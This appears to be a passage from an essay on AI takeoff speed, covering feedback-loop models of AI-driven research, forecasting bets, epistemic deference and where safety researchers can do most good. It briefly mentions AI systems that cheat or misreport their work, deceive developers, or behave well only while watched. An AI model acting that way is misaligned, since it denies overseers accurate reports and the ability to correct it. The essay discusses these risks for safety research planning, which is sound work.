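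Davidson and Eth co-wrote Chan's paper, which uses the same basic equation as their earlier work, so its agreement with that work isn't independent confirmation. If the equation leaves out something important, all of these models may be wrong in the same direction.

### The time it takes to go around the loop

The equation assumes that every improvement speeds up research without delay. At an *r* of 1.2, the worked example would reach infinite efficiency after about 46 months. Nobody expects that to happen, which raises the question of where the equation stops working.

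Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, answers this by counting separate trips around the feedback loop. In each trip, an AI system designs, trains and tests an improvement, which then helps with the next one. Ord calls the length of a trip the "generation time." He proves that ability can grow to infinity in a finite time only if two things are true:

1. The generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that, even with infinitely many of them, their total is finite.
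2. The improvements add up to an unlimited total.

In an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, progress is continuous and still too fast to react to. Suppose AI takes two years to double the speed of computers, then does the same work twice as fast on the new machines. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so all the doublings together take four years.

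Even if generation times approach zero, ability may not become infinite in a finite time. Suppose generation *n* takes 24/*n* months, so the generations last 24 months, then 12, then 8, then 6. The first ten take nearly six years, and the first hundred take a little over ten years. The total time grows without limit, so ability is still finite at any given date, however large each improvement is.

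Ord thinks generation times will probably stop shrinking eventually. AI may be able to rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but training a new model from scratch takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. He expects progress to accelerate while AI shortens generation times, then continue at a fast but steady rate, and finally level off as systems approach some limit.

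This makes infinite growth much less plausible but offers little protection against progress too fast to react to. If every generation took a month and made AI ten times more capable, AI would become a trillion times more capable in a year. Ord warns that even a tenfold speedup of today's progress would be dangerous, because society would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

A minimum generation time could even make progress less smooth. After ten doublings in the worked example with an *r* of 1.2, the equation predicts that efficiency will more than quadruple in the next three months. If each generation takes three months to train, progress can stay on that curve only if the next system is more than four times as efficient as the current one, and the one after that improves by even more. Researchers would see a series of growing steps instead of a smooth curve, and eventually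 it would be hard to call each system only moderately better than the last.

Ord suggests that governments consider requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times. These reports would also help safety researchers by showing how often they can expect a new system to test. But Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can't prove whether an explosion will continue. For example, if AI grew 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, it would be accelerating, but that pattern could continue indefinitely without ever reaching infinity.

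### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

Tadepalli challenges another assumption of the basic equation, that enough copies of a mediocre researcher can replace a brilliant one. His model separates progress in capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much work it does per chip on those tasks.

An intelligence explosion requires AI to become more efficient and to learn new tasks, with the returns to both kinds of progress above 1. If AI becomes very efficient but can't learn new tasks, people have to do the remaining work and everything else has to wait for them, as in the earlier example of a research project that is nine-tenths automated. If AI learns more tasks without becoming more efficient, a company has to spread the same chips over more work.

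For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a continuous growth rate of 0.92 a year by the rate for research staff at leading companies, 0.86, and gets 1.07. At these rates, efficiency doubles about every nine months and staff about every ten. For capability, he gets 3.45, which he estimates by combining METR's time horizon with the lengths of the 96 test tasks that skilled people had completed while being timed. In his model, each time the horizon doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60 percent of the research work that still needed people.

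Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the runs, and only the capability return was above 1 in another 37 percent. He cautions that 49 percent isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

More usefully, he found that efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the runs. Researchers also know least about efficiency. One of his sources implies that each year it improves by only about 9 percent, while another implies that it more than triples. Dividing these by the same growth in staff gives returns of about 0.1 and 1.4. At 0.1, feedback would hardly matter, while at 1.4 it would be strong enough to accelerate progress. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model,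 more than all the other inputs together.

The capability figure is less certain than it looks. METR's tasks take people at most about 16 hours, but research projects can last for months, so Tadepalli has to assume that the pattern among short tasks continues among much longer ones. He also omits the chips needed for experiments. His model always leaves some work for people, so it can't describe fully automated research, and it treats an AI with better research taste than any person only as a gain in efficiency.

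### How strong is the feedback now?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's researchers divided the company's model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each kind by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic has acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings, and Tadepalli notes that it hasn't published the ratings for individual tasks.

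A large rise in this share can have a modest effect at first. If AI did its 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI might also help people with their part of the work, but the supervised tasks do take some time, so 1.35 is a rough estimate of the speedup from this share alone.

Between March and August, the share rose by 5 percentage points a month. Purely as an illustration, if that rate continued, the share would reach 50 percent in about five months, 75 percent in ten and 95 percent in fourteen. Research could speed up at most twofold at 50 percent, fourfold at 75 and twentyfold at 95. The share would rise steadily, but most of the acceleration would come in the last few months. A researcher who waited for clear evidence of faster progress would have little time left to act on it.

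Figures for code are harder to interpret, because more code isn't the same as more progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of production code. But if coding used to be a third of the work and now goes eight times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.4 times faster. The Decoder also describes the real productivity gain as unclear.

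Tom Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback more directly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They asked when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more people or chips. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the evidence, the productivity gains have not reached that point, though newer systems are probably getting close.

Current systems also have weaknesses that measuring a share of tasks can hide. They sometimes cheat or misreport their work, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. If those failures occur at steps that everything else depends on, people will remain the bottleneck for longer than the index suggests.

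AI does a quickly growing share of AI research, but the figures published so far don't show that the loop can sustain itself. To find out, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their spending between staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Companies usually keep this private.

### How much warning would a smooth curve give?

People who find gradual progress reassuring expect to have time to test weaker systems and, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, to win over governments. Both take calendar time, which continuous progress doesn't guarantee.

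Gloor pointed out that if new systems appear every two months along a steep curve, the smoothness of the curve gives no useful warning. Suppose developers catch a system clumsily deceiving them in January. Researchers might need a month to confirm it, two months to understand the cause and three to test a remedy. By July, the developers have built three more systems. If each is twice as capable as the one before, the remedy has to work on a system eight times as capable as the one caught in January. The mild case does come first, as Shah expected in 2019, but researchers can't learn from it before much more capable systems exist.

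The problem also gets worse as progress accelerates. In the worked example with an *r* of 1.2, efficiency has doubled by the time a six-month safety project started on the first day ends. If the same project started after the tenth doubling, less than three years later, efficiency would rise nearly fortyfold before it ended, assuming the equation still held. Outside researchers would have even less time, because AI companies use new systems internally before releasing them.

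AI could also speed up safety research, which would help a great deal if it sped up safety and capabilities work equally. But some safety work may be hard to hand over to AI. People may want to check for themselves that a system is trustworthy before they let it judge its successor. If people have to do a quarter of the work on a safety project, the project can go at most four times faster, while capabilities work that needs people for only a twentieth of it can go up to twenty times faster.

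As Kulveit pointed out, developers could still pause partway through the rise in capabilities if competition allowed it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities can rise within a given period, which could give researchers the months they need.

A researcher who adopts continuous takeoff as a premise therefore also needs to assume a pace, and to compare the time between new systems with the time a safety project takes. If a project takes six months and developers build one system a year, the researcher can sensibly test a method on the current system and adjust it for the next. If developers build one every two months, the method has to work on systems at least three generations ahead. Researchers can test whether it does with the earlier experiment, in which weak systems monitor increasingly strong ones.

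## How much weight do people who still expect a fast takeoff deserve?

Yudkowsky, Soares and Byrnes know the arguments for smooth progress and still reject them. A researcher who finds those arguments convincing has to decide whether the disagreement is itself a reason to be less sure. Shah thought so in 2019, when he held back from fully accepting continuous takeoff.

Suppose a researcher estimates the chance of a jump at 10 percent based on their own arguments, while the people who expect one put it at 70 percent. If the researcher gives those people a quarter of the weight, the all-things-considered estimate is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 70 = 25 percent. Giving them half the weight would make it 40 percent. Some forecasters average the logarithms of the odds instead, which gives 19 percent with a quarter of the weight.

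### When equals disagree

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. David Christensen, in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One is confident that each owes $43, and the other that each owes $45. They have been equally accurate in the past. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely.

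Adam Elga turned this into a general rule in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Before you think about a question, you can estimate how likely you are to be the one who is right if you and another person end up disagreeing. Under Elga's rule, that estimate should be your confidence that you are right once you do disagree. With a true peer it is 50 percent, however compelling your own reasoning feels, because your peer's reasoning feels compelling to them too.

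Thomas Kelly objected in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that this rule ignores who reasoned well. If one friend added the bill correctly and the other forgot the tip, the evidence supports the first friend's answer, and the other's mistake doesn't change that. But both friends think they added correctly. Kelly later moderated his position, arguing that a peer's disagreement is some evidence of a mistake but has to be weighed together with the original evidence.

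Applying Elga's rule requires a way to tell who is a peer. Friends who have split a hundred bills can compare how often each was right, but nobody has a track record of forecasting AI takeoffs. Elga saw a similar difficulty in political disputes such as the one over abortion, where the two sides also disagree about many related questions. Each side therefore has reasons, by its own standards, to think the other less reliable. Christiano and Yudkowsky likewise disagree about evolution, economic growth and how startups succeed, so Elga's rule lets each give the other less than half the weight. This is reasonable up to a point, but it can become an excuse for ignoring anyone who disagrees with you on enough questions.

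Kelly's later position fits the takeoff debate best, because the evidence is much better on some questions than on others. Researchers have repeatedly predicted the test scores of larger models from smaller ones, so a dissenter's opinion should change a forecast about the next model very little. There is far less evidence about what will happen once AI does most AI research. Both sides have to judge which analogies fit, so an informed person's disagreement should count for more.

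### Lewis and Yudkowsky on modesty

Two writers in the community around LessWrong took opposite sides of a broader version of this dispute in 2017. Gregory Lewis argued in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that people should give their own opinion no more weight than that of anyone else who is similarly well informed. He thought they could still work out what they would believe on their own and argue for it, but should act on the opinion that emerges from the whole group.

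In his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky argued that whether to trust a group depends on whether its members gain anything by being right. His main example is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he had thought was far too tight. He sided with a few economists who said so on their blogs, because the bank's officials did not suffer personally for a bad policy. The bank loosened its policy in 2013, and Yudkowsky believes the results proved the bloggers right.

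Remembering a few times when you were right and the experts were wrong is weak evidence, since people tend to forget the times they lost such disagreements. And someone who decides that a whole profession has gone wrong is relying on the same judgment that a modest person would doubt. But Yudkowsky's test is useful for takeoff. A company that predicts chip prices badly loses money, whereas hardly anyone loses anything by being wrong about a takeoff that may be years away, so no group, including Yudkowsky's, has earned much deference on this question.

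Lewis's view also gives the fast side less weight than Shah's remark might suggest. Modesty means following the informed group, but it doesn't specify which group that is. People at MIRI make up a large part of those who have studied takeoff closely, but only a tiny minority of those who build AI systems.

Reporting only the final estimate also causes double counting. Suppose Shah moves from 90 percent to 75 percent because of MIRI's opinion. If a colleague then treats MIRI's opinion and Shah's 75 percent as separate evidence, MIRI's opinion counts twice. Researchers can avoid this by publishing two numbers, one based only on their own arguments and one adjusted for disagreement.

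### Twenty people may count as two

Many people who expect a fast takeoff learned the arguments from Yudkowsky's essays or have worked with him. If he made a mistake, they probably share it, so each additional believer adds less evidence than the first.

Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If *n* people make errors of similar size, and ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, their average opinion is as informative as

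n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 people count as 1.9 and 200 people count as 1.99. No number of additional people can bring the total above 2.

The discount also applies to people who expect smooth progress, many of whom have read the same essay by Christiano. Suppose there are 20 people on each side. If the correlation is 0.9 among those who expect a jump and 0.3 among the rest, the first group counts as about one person and the second as about three. The first group then deserves 27 percent of the weight instead of half, and the estimate in the earlier example falls from 40 percent to 26 percent. If both groups are equally correlated, each side keeps half the weight.

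Nobody has measured these correlations, but a researcher can ask how each person formed their opinion. Byrnes bases his model on neuroscience, so his support for a jump adds more evidence than support from someone who repeats the nuclear-pile analogy. Someone who changed sides after checking the arguments also adds more evidence than someone who never doubted them.

### Fourteen months without a rebuttal

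SoerenMind also thought people who expect a fast takeoff were less likely to be right the longer they went without properly answering their critics. The lack of a proper answer is good evidence against them only if one would probably have appeared by then.

Suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 40 percent chance that the fast side has a strong rebuttal. If it does, there is a 60 percent chance that nobody would have published it yet. If it doesn't, the chance of silence is 90 percent, since somebody might still have published a weak reply. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of a strong rebuttal after 14 months of silence:

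(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.24 / 0.78 ≈ 31 percent

So the silence lowers the probability that a strong rebuttal exists from 40 percent to 31. It lowers the probability of a jump even less. If a jump is 35 percent likely when a strong rebuttal exists and 10 percent likely when it doesn't, the researcher's estimate of a jump falls only from 20 percent to 18.

Bensinger's explanation makes the silence even weaker evidence. He wrote that MIRI was trying to spend as little research time as possible outside its main technical work, and that its views on takeoff had many parts to explain. If busy people with a strong rebuttal would stay silent 85 percent of the time, the probability that they have one is 39 percent, almost the same as the starting estimate.

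People without a good answer might also say they lacked time, and MIRI considered the issue important. A researcher who finds the excuse only partly convincing might use 75 percent for the chance of silence, which gives 36 percent. Some people in this field also keep their reasons private because they fear helping someone build dangerous AI. That makes silence less informative, but it leaves others with no argument to check.

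SoerenMind's point that the weight should keep falling holds only if each new period of silence is new evidence. If every 14 months of silence counted as much as the first 14, the 40 percent would fall to 23 percent after two such periods and 16 percent after three. But an organization too busy to reply one year will probably be too busy the next, so the later years of silence add little evidence.

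After Yudkowsky's long reply in 2021, researchers could judge the rebuttal itself, which is much stronger evidence than the earlier silence. Suppose a strong rebuttal would convince a careful reader 70 percent of the time and a weak one 10 percent of the time. A reader who again starts out 40 percent confident that the rebuttal is strong should move to 82 percent if it convinces them and to 18 percent if it doesn't. Yudkowsky's reply partly succeeded. It seriously weakened the claim that a slightly worse AI would have nearly the same effect on the world, but it offered little that could help predict a jump.

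The two sides were also closer than SoerenMind's question implied. In a discussion that followed, Christiano, the best-known advocate of smooth progress, gave about a 30 percent chance to fast takeoff as defined by his own output test, and perhaps 10 to 20 percent to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagined.

### The olympiad bet

The 2021 debate produced one clear disagreement that later events could settle. It concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the best high-school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would reach the gold-medal standard at that contest. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 percent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16.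 Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve a contest's hardest problem, and Yudkowsky gave no number for that.

The deadline was ambiguous because Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano meant the contest that July. On the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold prediction market about the bet, Christiano said he would have given 10 percent if an AI could attempt the 2025 problems until December. He also ruled out partial credit and any changes to the system after its developers had seen the problems.

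The ambiguity turned out not to matter, because in July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. The contest's own graders checked its answers, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI announced the same score for one of its models, based on grading by three former medalists. Neither system solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest. The market closed that December, and Christiano confirmed the result, according to a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

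Yudkowsky had given the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had. On the simplest calculation, someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, raising his share of the weight from 50 to 67 percent. If Christiano had won, his weight relative to Yudkowsky's would have risen by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, because both men had expected no gold medal.

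In the earlier example, the fast side started with a quarter of the weight. Doubling its weight relative to the other side raises its share to 40 percent and the estimated chance of a jump from 25 percent to 34. That is far too much for one bet, because neither man had studied the question for long and being right about mathematics contests is only loosely related to being right about takeoff. A commenter suggested a factor of about 1.05 instead of 2, and Christiano largely agreed that doubling was unreasonable. With the smaller factor, the 25 percent rises to just under 26.

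Rewarding whoever gave the higher probability also has the odd effect of giving credit to people who offered no theory of takeoff. One such commenter on the post gave 30 percent, based on what he called an intuition that it would be easier than most people thought. By the simple calculation, he earned nearly twice as much credit against Christiano as Yudkowsky did.

Christiano had expected to learn more than this from losing. He wrote in 2022 that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 percent to 50 percent, because it would suggest that engineering effort mattered more than the steady growth of models. For that shift to fit with the 8 percent chance he had given a gold medal, he must have thought one about 13 percent likely if a hard takeoff was coming and 6 percent likely if not. But he also noted that there was hardly any earlier trend to extend and that few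 people had invested in automated proofs, so a surprise wouldn't count against his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields.

The details of the gold medal result gave little support for a jump in ability. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compares the problems on a difficulty scale devised by the coach of the American team. The five problems that the systems solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the one they failed was rated 50. A DeepMind system had already solved a problem rated 40 at the 2024 contest, where it scored 28 points, though it needed two to three days of computing and experts to translate the problems. Epoch AI concludes that the 2025 systems were more reliable but showed no clearly new ability. The 2025 contest also favored Yudkowsky's side of the bet because it had only one hard problem instead of the usual two.

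OpenAI's result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad gives some support to people who expect a fast takeoff. It came from a general-purpose language model, not a specialized mathematics system, and it surprised many of the company's own researchers, according to one of them in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). An advance that one small team makes in private can look like a jump to everyone else. But DeepMind reached the same score by a somewhat different route, so neither company was far ahead.

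The result is better evidence about pace. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* also reproduces forecasters' median date for an AI winning gold, which moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later and 2026 by July 2024. Christiano said on Manifold that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He said he had also overestimated how hard the problems were, which he considers a common mistake among people judging their own field, but he didn't think this was the main explanation. For a safety researcher, the bet is a reason to expect milestones sooner, but almost no reason to expect one system to leap past the rest.

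Other bets would have tested takeoff more directly, but they would take too long to settle. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a 25 percent chance that automation would push economic growth above 10 percent a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Yudkowsky thought rapid growth before the end of the world was much less likely. Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end, and winning would then be of little use to him.

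### What surveys can add

Surveys reach people outside this small circle. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks within two years of that point, and a 20 percent chance of explosive technological progress in the same period.

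*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. One question was about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. A little over half of those who answered thought the argument had at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct.

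The median of 10 percent and the majority who gave even odds don't contradict each other, because the questions describe different events. The same is true of most probabilities that people quote in this debate:

| Who | What they were estimating | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, after the 2021 debate | World output doubles in one year before it has finished doubling over four | About 30 percent |
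| Christiano, at the same time | The more extreme takeoff that Yudkowsky imagines | 10 to 20 percent |
| AI researchers, in Grace and colleagues' survey | AI is vastly better than people at everything within two years of matching them | Median of 10 percent |
| AI researchers, in the 2023 survey | Technological progress becomes over ten times faster in less than five years | A slight majority gave about even odds or better |

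Only Christiano's second estimate is close to a forecast of a jump. The others concern speed, and a continuous takeoff could satisfy all of them, so the 2023 majority's answers don't count as votes for a discontinuous takeoff.

The researchers in these surveys know how to build AI systems, but most have probably spent little time thinking about takeoff. Their answers also depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey, their forecasts for two similar milestones were 69 years apart. Their opinions are useful mainly because they formed them more independently than people who all read the same forum.

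The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters," people with unusually good records at prediction. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. This is a forecast of when takeoff starts, so it is less relevant to takeoff speed than it may seem. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 might think takeoff will then last a weekend or 20 years.

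The question was also about when most panelists would *agree* that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as when it will exist. The institute has had trouble with similar wording before, and revised the report on its first results after a reader showed that the report confused forecasts of what panelists would say with forecasts of AI itself (described in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*).

The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers another round of the panel, with questions written to test whether AI that helps develop AI could set off an explosion of capabilities. It argues that recent test scores show the median expert substantially underestimating progress. This is the second case, after the olympiad forecasts, in which informed people expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. A researcher who defers to such panels about pace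 should therefore expect somewhat faster progress than the panels predict.

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a small pilot study with the institute that used a better question. It asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would more than triple in speed after AI matched top human researchers. The question specifies both what has to happen first and how large the acceleration must be, so people who answer differently are at least disagreeing about the same thing. Eighteen people are too few to settle much, but a larger survey could ask this question and add one about jumps, such as whether one system will gain two years' progress at once.

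Asking many people is also a good way to judge how uncertain to be. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If that holds for takeoff, a researcher should consider a range of outcomes about 1.4 times as wide as the one a typical expert would give. A researcher who has talked only to people who expect smooth progress and puts the chance of a jump at 1 percent is far more confident than Christiano was.

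## Under which premise does one more researcher do more good?

A researcher who puts the chance of a jump at 20 percent still doesn't know which scenario to work on, because that also depends on how much the work would help in each. Hospitals buy backup generators even though the power rarely fails, because a generator may save every patient in intensive care during a blackout. For the same reason, working on an unlikely kind of takeoff can be the better choice.

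To compare the premises, a researcher can multiply each scenario's probability by its leverage, as in the earlier example with a 25 percent chance of a jump. Leverage is how much one more unit of safety work lowers the risk if that scenario is the real one. If the chance of a jump is 20 percent, work on the jump does more good only if its leverage is more than four times that of work on a takeoff without one. Shah had no model of a jump to work from in 2019, and lacking one lowers the leverage of work on a jump. Leverage also depends on how much work other people will do.

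### An early case for preparing for a fast takeoff

In *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, published by the Global Priorities Project in August 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that safety research should lean towards fast-takeoff scenarios, even though a slow takeoff would be the better outcome. They defined a fast takeoff as one that lasts months, weeks or days, and a slow takeoff as one that lasts years or decades. In a slow takeoff, they thought, the danger would look imminent to everybody, and public support for safety work could match or exceed support for work on climate change. That might bring in hundreds of times as much work as people had done before. A fast takeoff would leave no time for this, so each extra year of research should make more difference in that case.

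A simple model shows why other people's work matters so much. Nobody knows how hard it is to make AI safe, so assume that it takes somewhere between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. One more year of work prevents disaster only if everyone else's total, *W*, falls just short. The chance of that is about

1 / (W × ln 10,000)

The chance is about one in 9,200 if other people do 1,000 researcher-years of work, and one in 920,000 if they do 100,000. On these figures, a fast takeoff with a 1 percent probability deserves as much attention as a slow one with a 99 percent probability.

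The model depends on our not knowing how hard the problem is. If we knew the problem would take at least 10,000 researcher-years, an extra year would be useless in the fast case, because the field would fall far short either way. A commenter raised this point on the forum copy of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay. A reply recommended only a modest adjustment, since none of the arguments about the problem's difficulty seemed robust.

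Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, extended the reasoning to when to work. Other things being equal, he favored working early, and working on risks that might come early, because more people will be working on later risks.

The hundredfold ratio looks too high now. It assumes that most people will start to care only once takeoff has begun, but safety work done before then counts whether takeoff is fast or slow. If the field does 10,000 researcher-years beforehand and a slow takeoff adds 90,000, the ratio is 10. The argument also applies to any short takeoff, so it favors preparing for a continuous takeoff that lasts four months almost as much as for a jump.

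Cotton-Barratt and Ord limited their advice to technical research. Probability times leverage is the right measure only when the researcher's choice doesn't change the probability. Their counterexample is AI modeled closely on the brain, which would be hard to understand and control. Someone who assumed a fast takeoff would oppose building it. But if the AI is hard to understand, it may also have trouble improving itself, so building it might make a fast takeoff less likely. People who decide which kinds of AI to encourage therefore shouldn't assume either speed.

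### Who will do the safety work?

Buck Shlegeris made a related argument in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect...* (2022). In a fast takeoff, he wrote, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so the people who already worry about an AI catastrophe will do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems turn up first in weaker systems that can't kill anyone, and companies assign many people to them. In that case, the worried researchers should look for problems the companies will miss.

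He had changed his mind about several well-known proposals, such as using current AI systems to help people evaluate new ones, or having AI systems debate before a human judge. He now expected developers to use simple versions of these anyway. The people who proposed them had worked out how far such methods could go, which he thought was more like forecasting than inventing.

Shlegeris's point also affects researchers who assume continuous takeoff. Someone who spends two years testing chatbots for a fault that every company will find within six months has picked the more likely scenario but a project with almost no leverage. To avoid this, a researcher has to predict what will be obvious to companies and when. In a fast takeoff, it is enough to find a problem that needs solving and try to solve it.

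### Does early work help in a fast takeoff?

Early work often isn't useful, however scarce it is. In an essay on the timing of efforts to prevent catastrophes, Ord called this problem nearsightedness. Someone who works decades ahead may choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or do slowly what later tools would make easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done now has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

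In a slow takeoff, people can do much of the research after they see what they are dealing with. In a fast takeoff, all of it may have to be done beforehand. An extra researcher then adds more because less work gets done overall, but early work is still just as likely to miss the real problems. If people do a tenth as much safety work in a fast takeoff, but only one early project in ten turns out to be relevant, the two effects cancel and an extra researcher does about as much good under either premise.

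How well early safety research can anticipate the systems it is meant for depends on what causes the fast takeoff. If today's language models gradually take over AI research and progress then speeds up, the first systems in the takeoff will resemble ones that researchers can already study. If somebody discovers the brain-like method that Byrnes describes, experiments on language models may not apply well to the resulting systems. So early work is more likely to help in a fast continuous takeoff than in a jump caused by a new kind of AI, unless the researcher has a good understanding of how that kind of AI would work.

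Hanson drew a different conclusion from similar reasoning. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view in 2019 that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and could use the resources for something else meanwhile. A reply under the post *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, apparently from Hanson, makes an exception for the scenario in which one AI suddenly takes over the world, because there would be few visible signs and people would have to prepare far in advance. He agreed, in effect, that early work does the most good if takeoff is sudden, but he thought a sudden takeoff so unlikely that only a few people needed to keep watch.

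The post's author replied that funders can save money for later, but researchers can't save their labor. A researcher who ignores alignment this year doesn't create two more researchers in ten years. Waiting has also become less attractive since 2019, because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research and some of the information Hanson wanted to wait for has arrived.

It is also unclear how much a late rush of researchers would achieve. One commenter on the post guessed that a software team's output grows with the logarithm of its size, so going from 100 people to 10,000 would only double the output. Another pointed out that if safety needs a single breakthrough, and small teams search for it independently, a hundred times as many teams would have a far better chance of finding it. If the first commenter is closer to right, early work keeps much of its leverage even in a slow takeoff,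 because latecomers can't replace it. Ord counted the need for a long series of steps as a reason to start early, but it was the reason he was least sure of. The business examples he knew of suggested a lead of a couple of years at most.

### Does industry do the research that matters?

Companies have good reasons to fix faults they can see. If a customer-service bot invents a refund policy, customers complain and engineers correct it. But customers don't complain about a bot that behaves well only while someone is watching, so companies have less reason to fix it.

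John Wentworth builds his argument in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* on this difference. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong, and improve it. He argues that if this process works for AI alignment, people will probably survive. The worlds in which AI kills everyone are mostly ones where the process fails, so those are the ones to work on. Takeoff speed is only one factor in whether it fails. A jump would leave no time for a second attempt, but the process can also fail during a 20-year takeoff if a problem stays hidden.

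Ordinary product work may also make hidden problems worse. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. This removes faults that the raters notice, but it may also teach a model to give answers with faults they miss. So even if a slow takeoff brought in thousands of industry researchers, the most dangerous problems could remain as neglected as they would in a fast one.

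There are two good replies. First, people do sometimes notice a slightly misaligned system, as they did when social media feeds were optimized for clicks at users' expense, and a few small AI disasters would make the danger harder to ignore. Second, iteration can partly succeed. Companies might solve a problem in time only because safety researchers had already spent five years on it. How much this adds to the value of ordinary testing depends on how often industry would narrowly fail without help.

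Shlegeris's claim is therefore convincing for faults that annoy customers, but much less so for deception. In a continuous takeoff, crowding should considerably reduce the value of routine testing, but only slightly reduce the value of looking for concealed misbehavior.

### A worked example

In this example, a researcher can either test safety methods on current systems or develop theory for a method that has to work the first time. The table gives the value of a year of each kind of work if the scenario at the top of the column is real. These payoffs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

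| | Continuous takeoff | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on current systems | 1 | 0 |
| Theory meant to work first time | 0.1 | 3 |

With a 20 percent chance of a jump, the values are:

- Testing: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80
- Theory: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.68

Testing does slightly more good. If *p* is the probability of a jump, testing and theory do equal good when 1 − *p* = 0.1(1 − *p*) + 3*p*, which gives a *p* of 23 percent. Above that, theory does more good, even though continuous takeoff may still be more than three times as likely as a jump.

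Shlegeris's point lowers the value of testing. If companies would do half of the testing anyway, a year of it is worth only 0.5 in a continuous takeoff. The break-even probability then falls to 12 percent, and at 20 percent theory is worth 0.68 and testing 0.40. Christiano gave a probability of 10 to 20 percent to the extreme kind of takeoff that Yudkowsky imagines. For someone in that range, a guess about how much testing companies will do can matter more than further study of takeoff.

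The payoff of 3 is the least well-supported number in the table. It reflects how few people would have prepared for a jump, but it assumes that the theory would apply to whatever system made the jump. If nearsightedness cuts the payoff to 0.3, the break-even probability rises to 75 percent without crowding and 57 percent with it. A researcher who can't say why a piece of theory would apply to an unfamiliar system should use a figure closer to 0.3 than to 3.

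| Assumptions | Choose theory if a jump is likelier than |
|---|---|
| Payoffs as first given | 23 percent |
| Companies do half the testing | 12 percent |
| Theory is a tenth as useful in a jump | 75 percent |
| Both changes | 57 percent |

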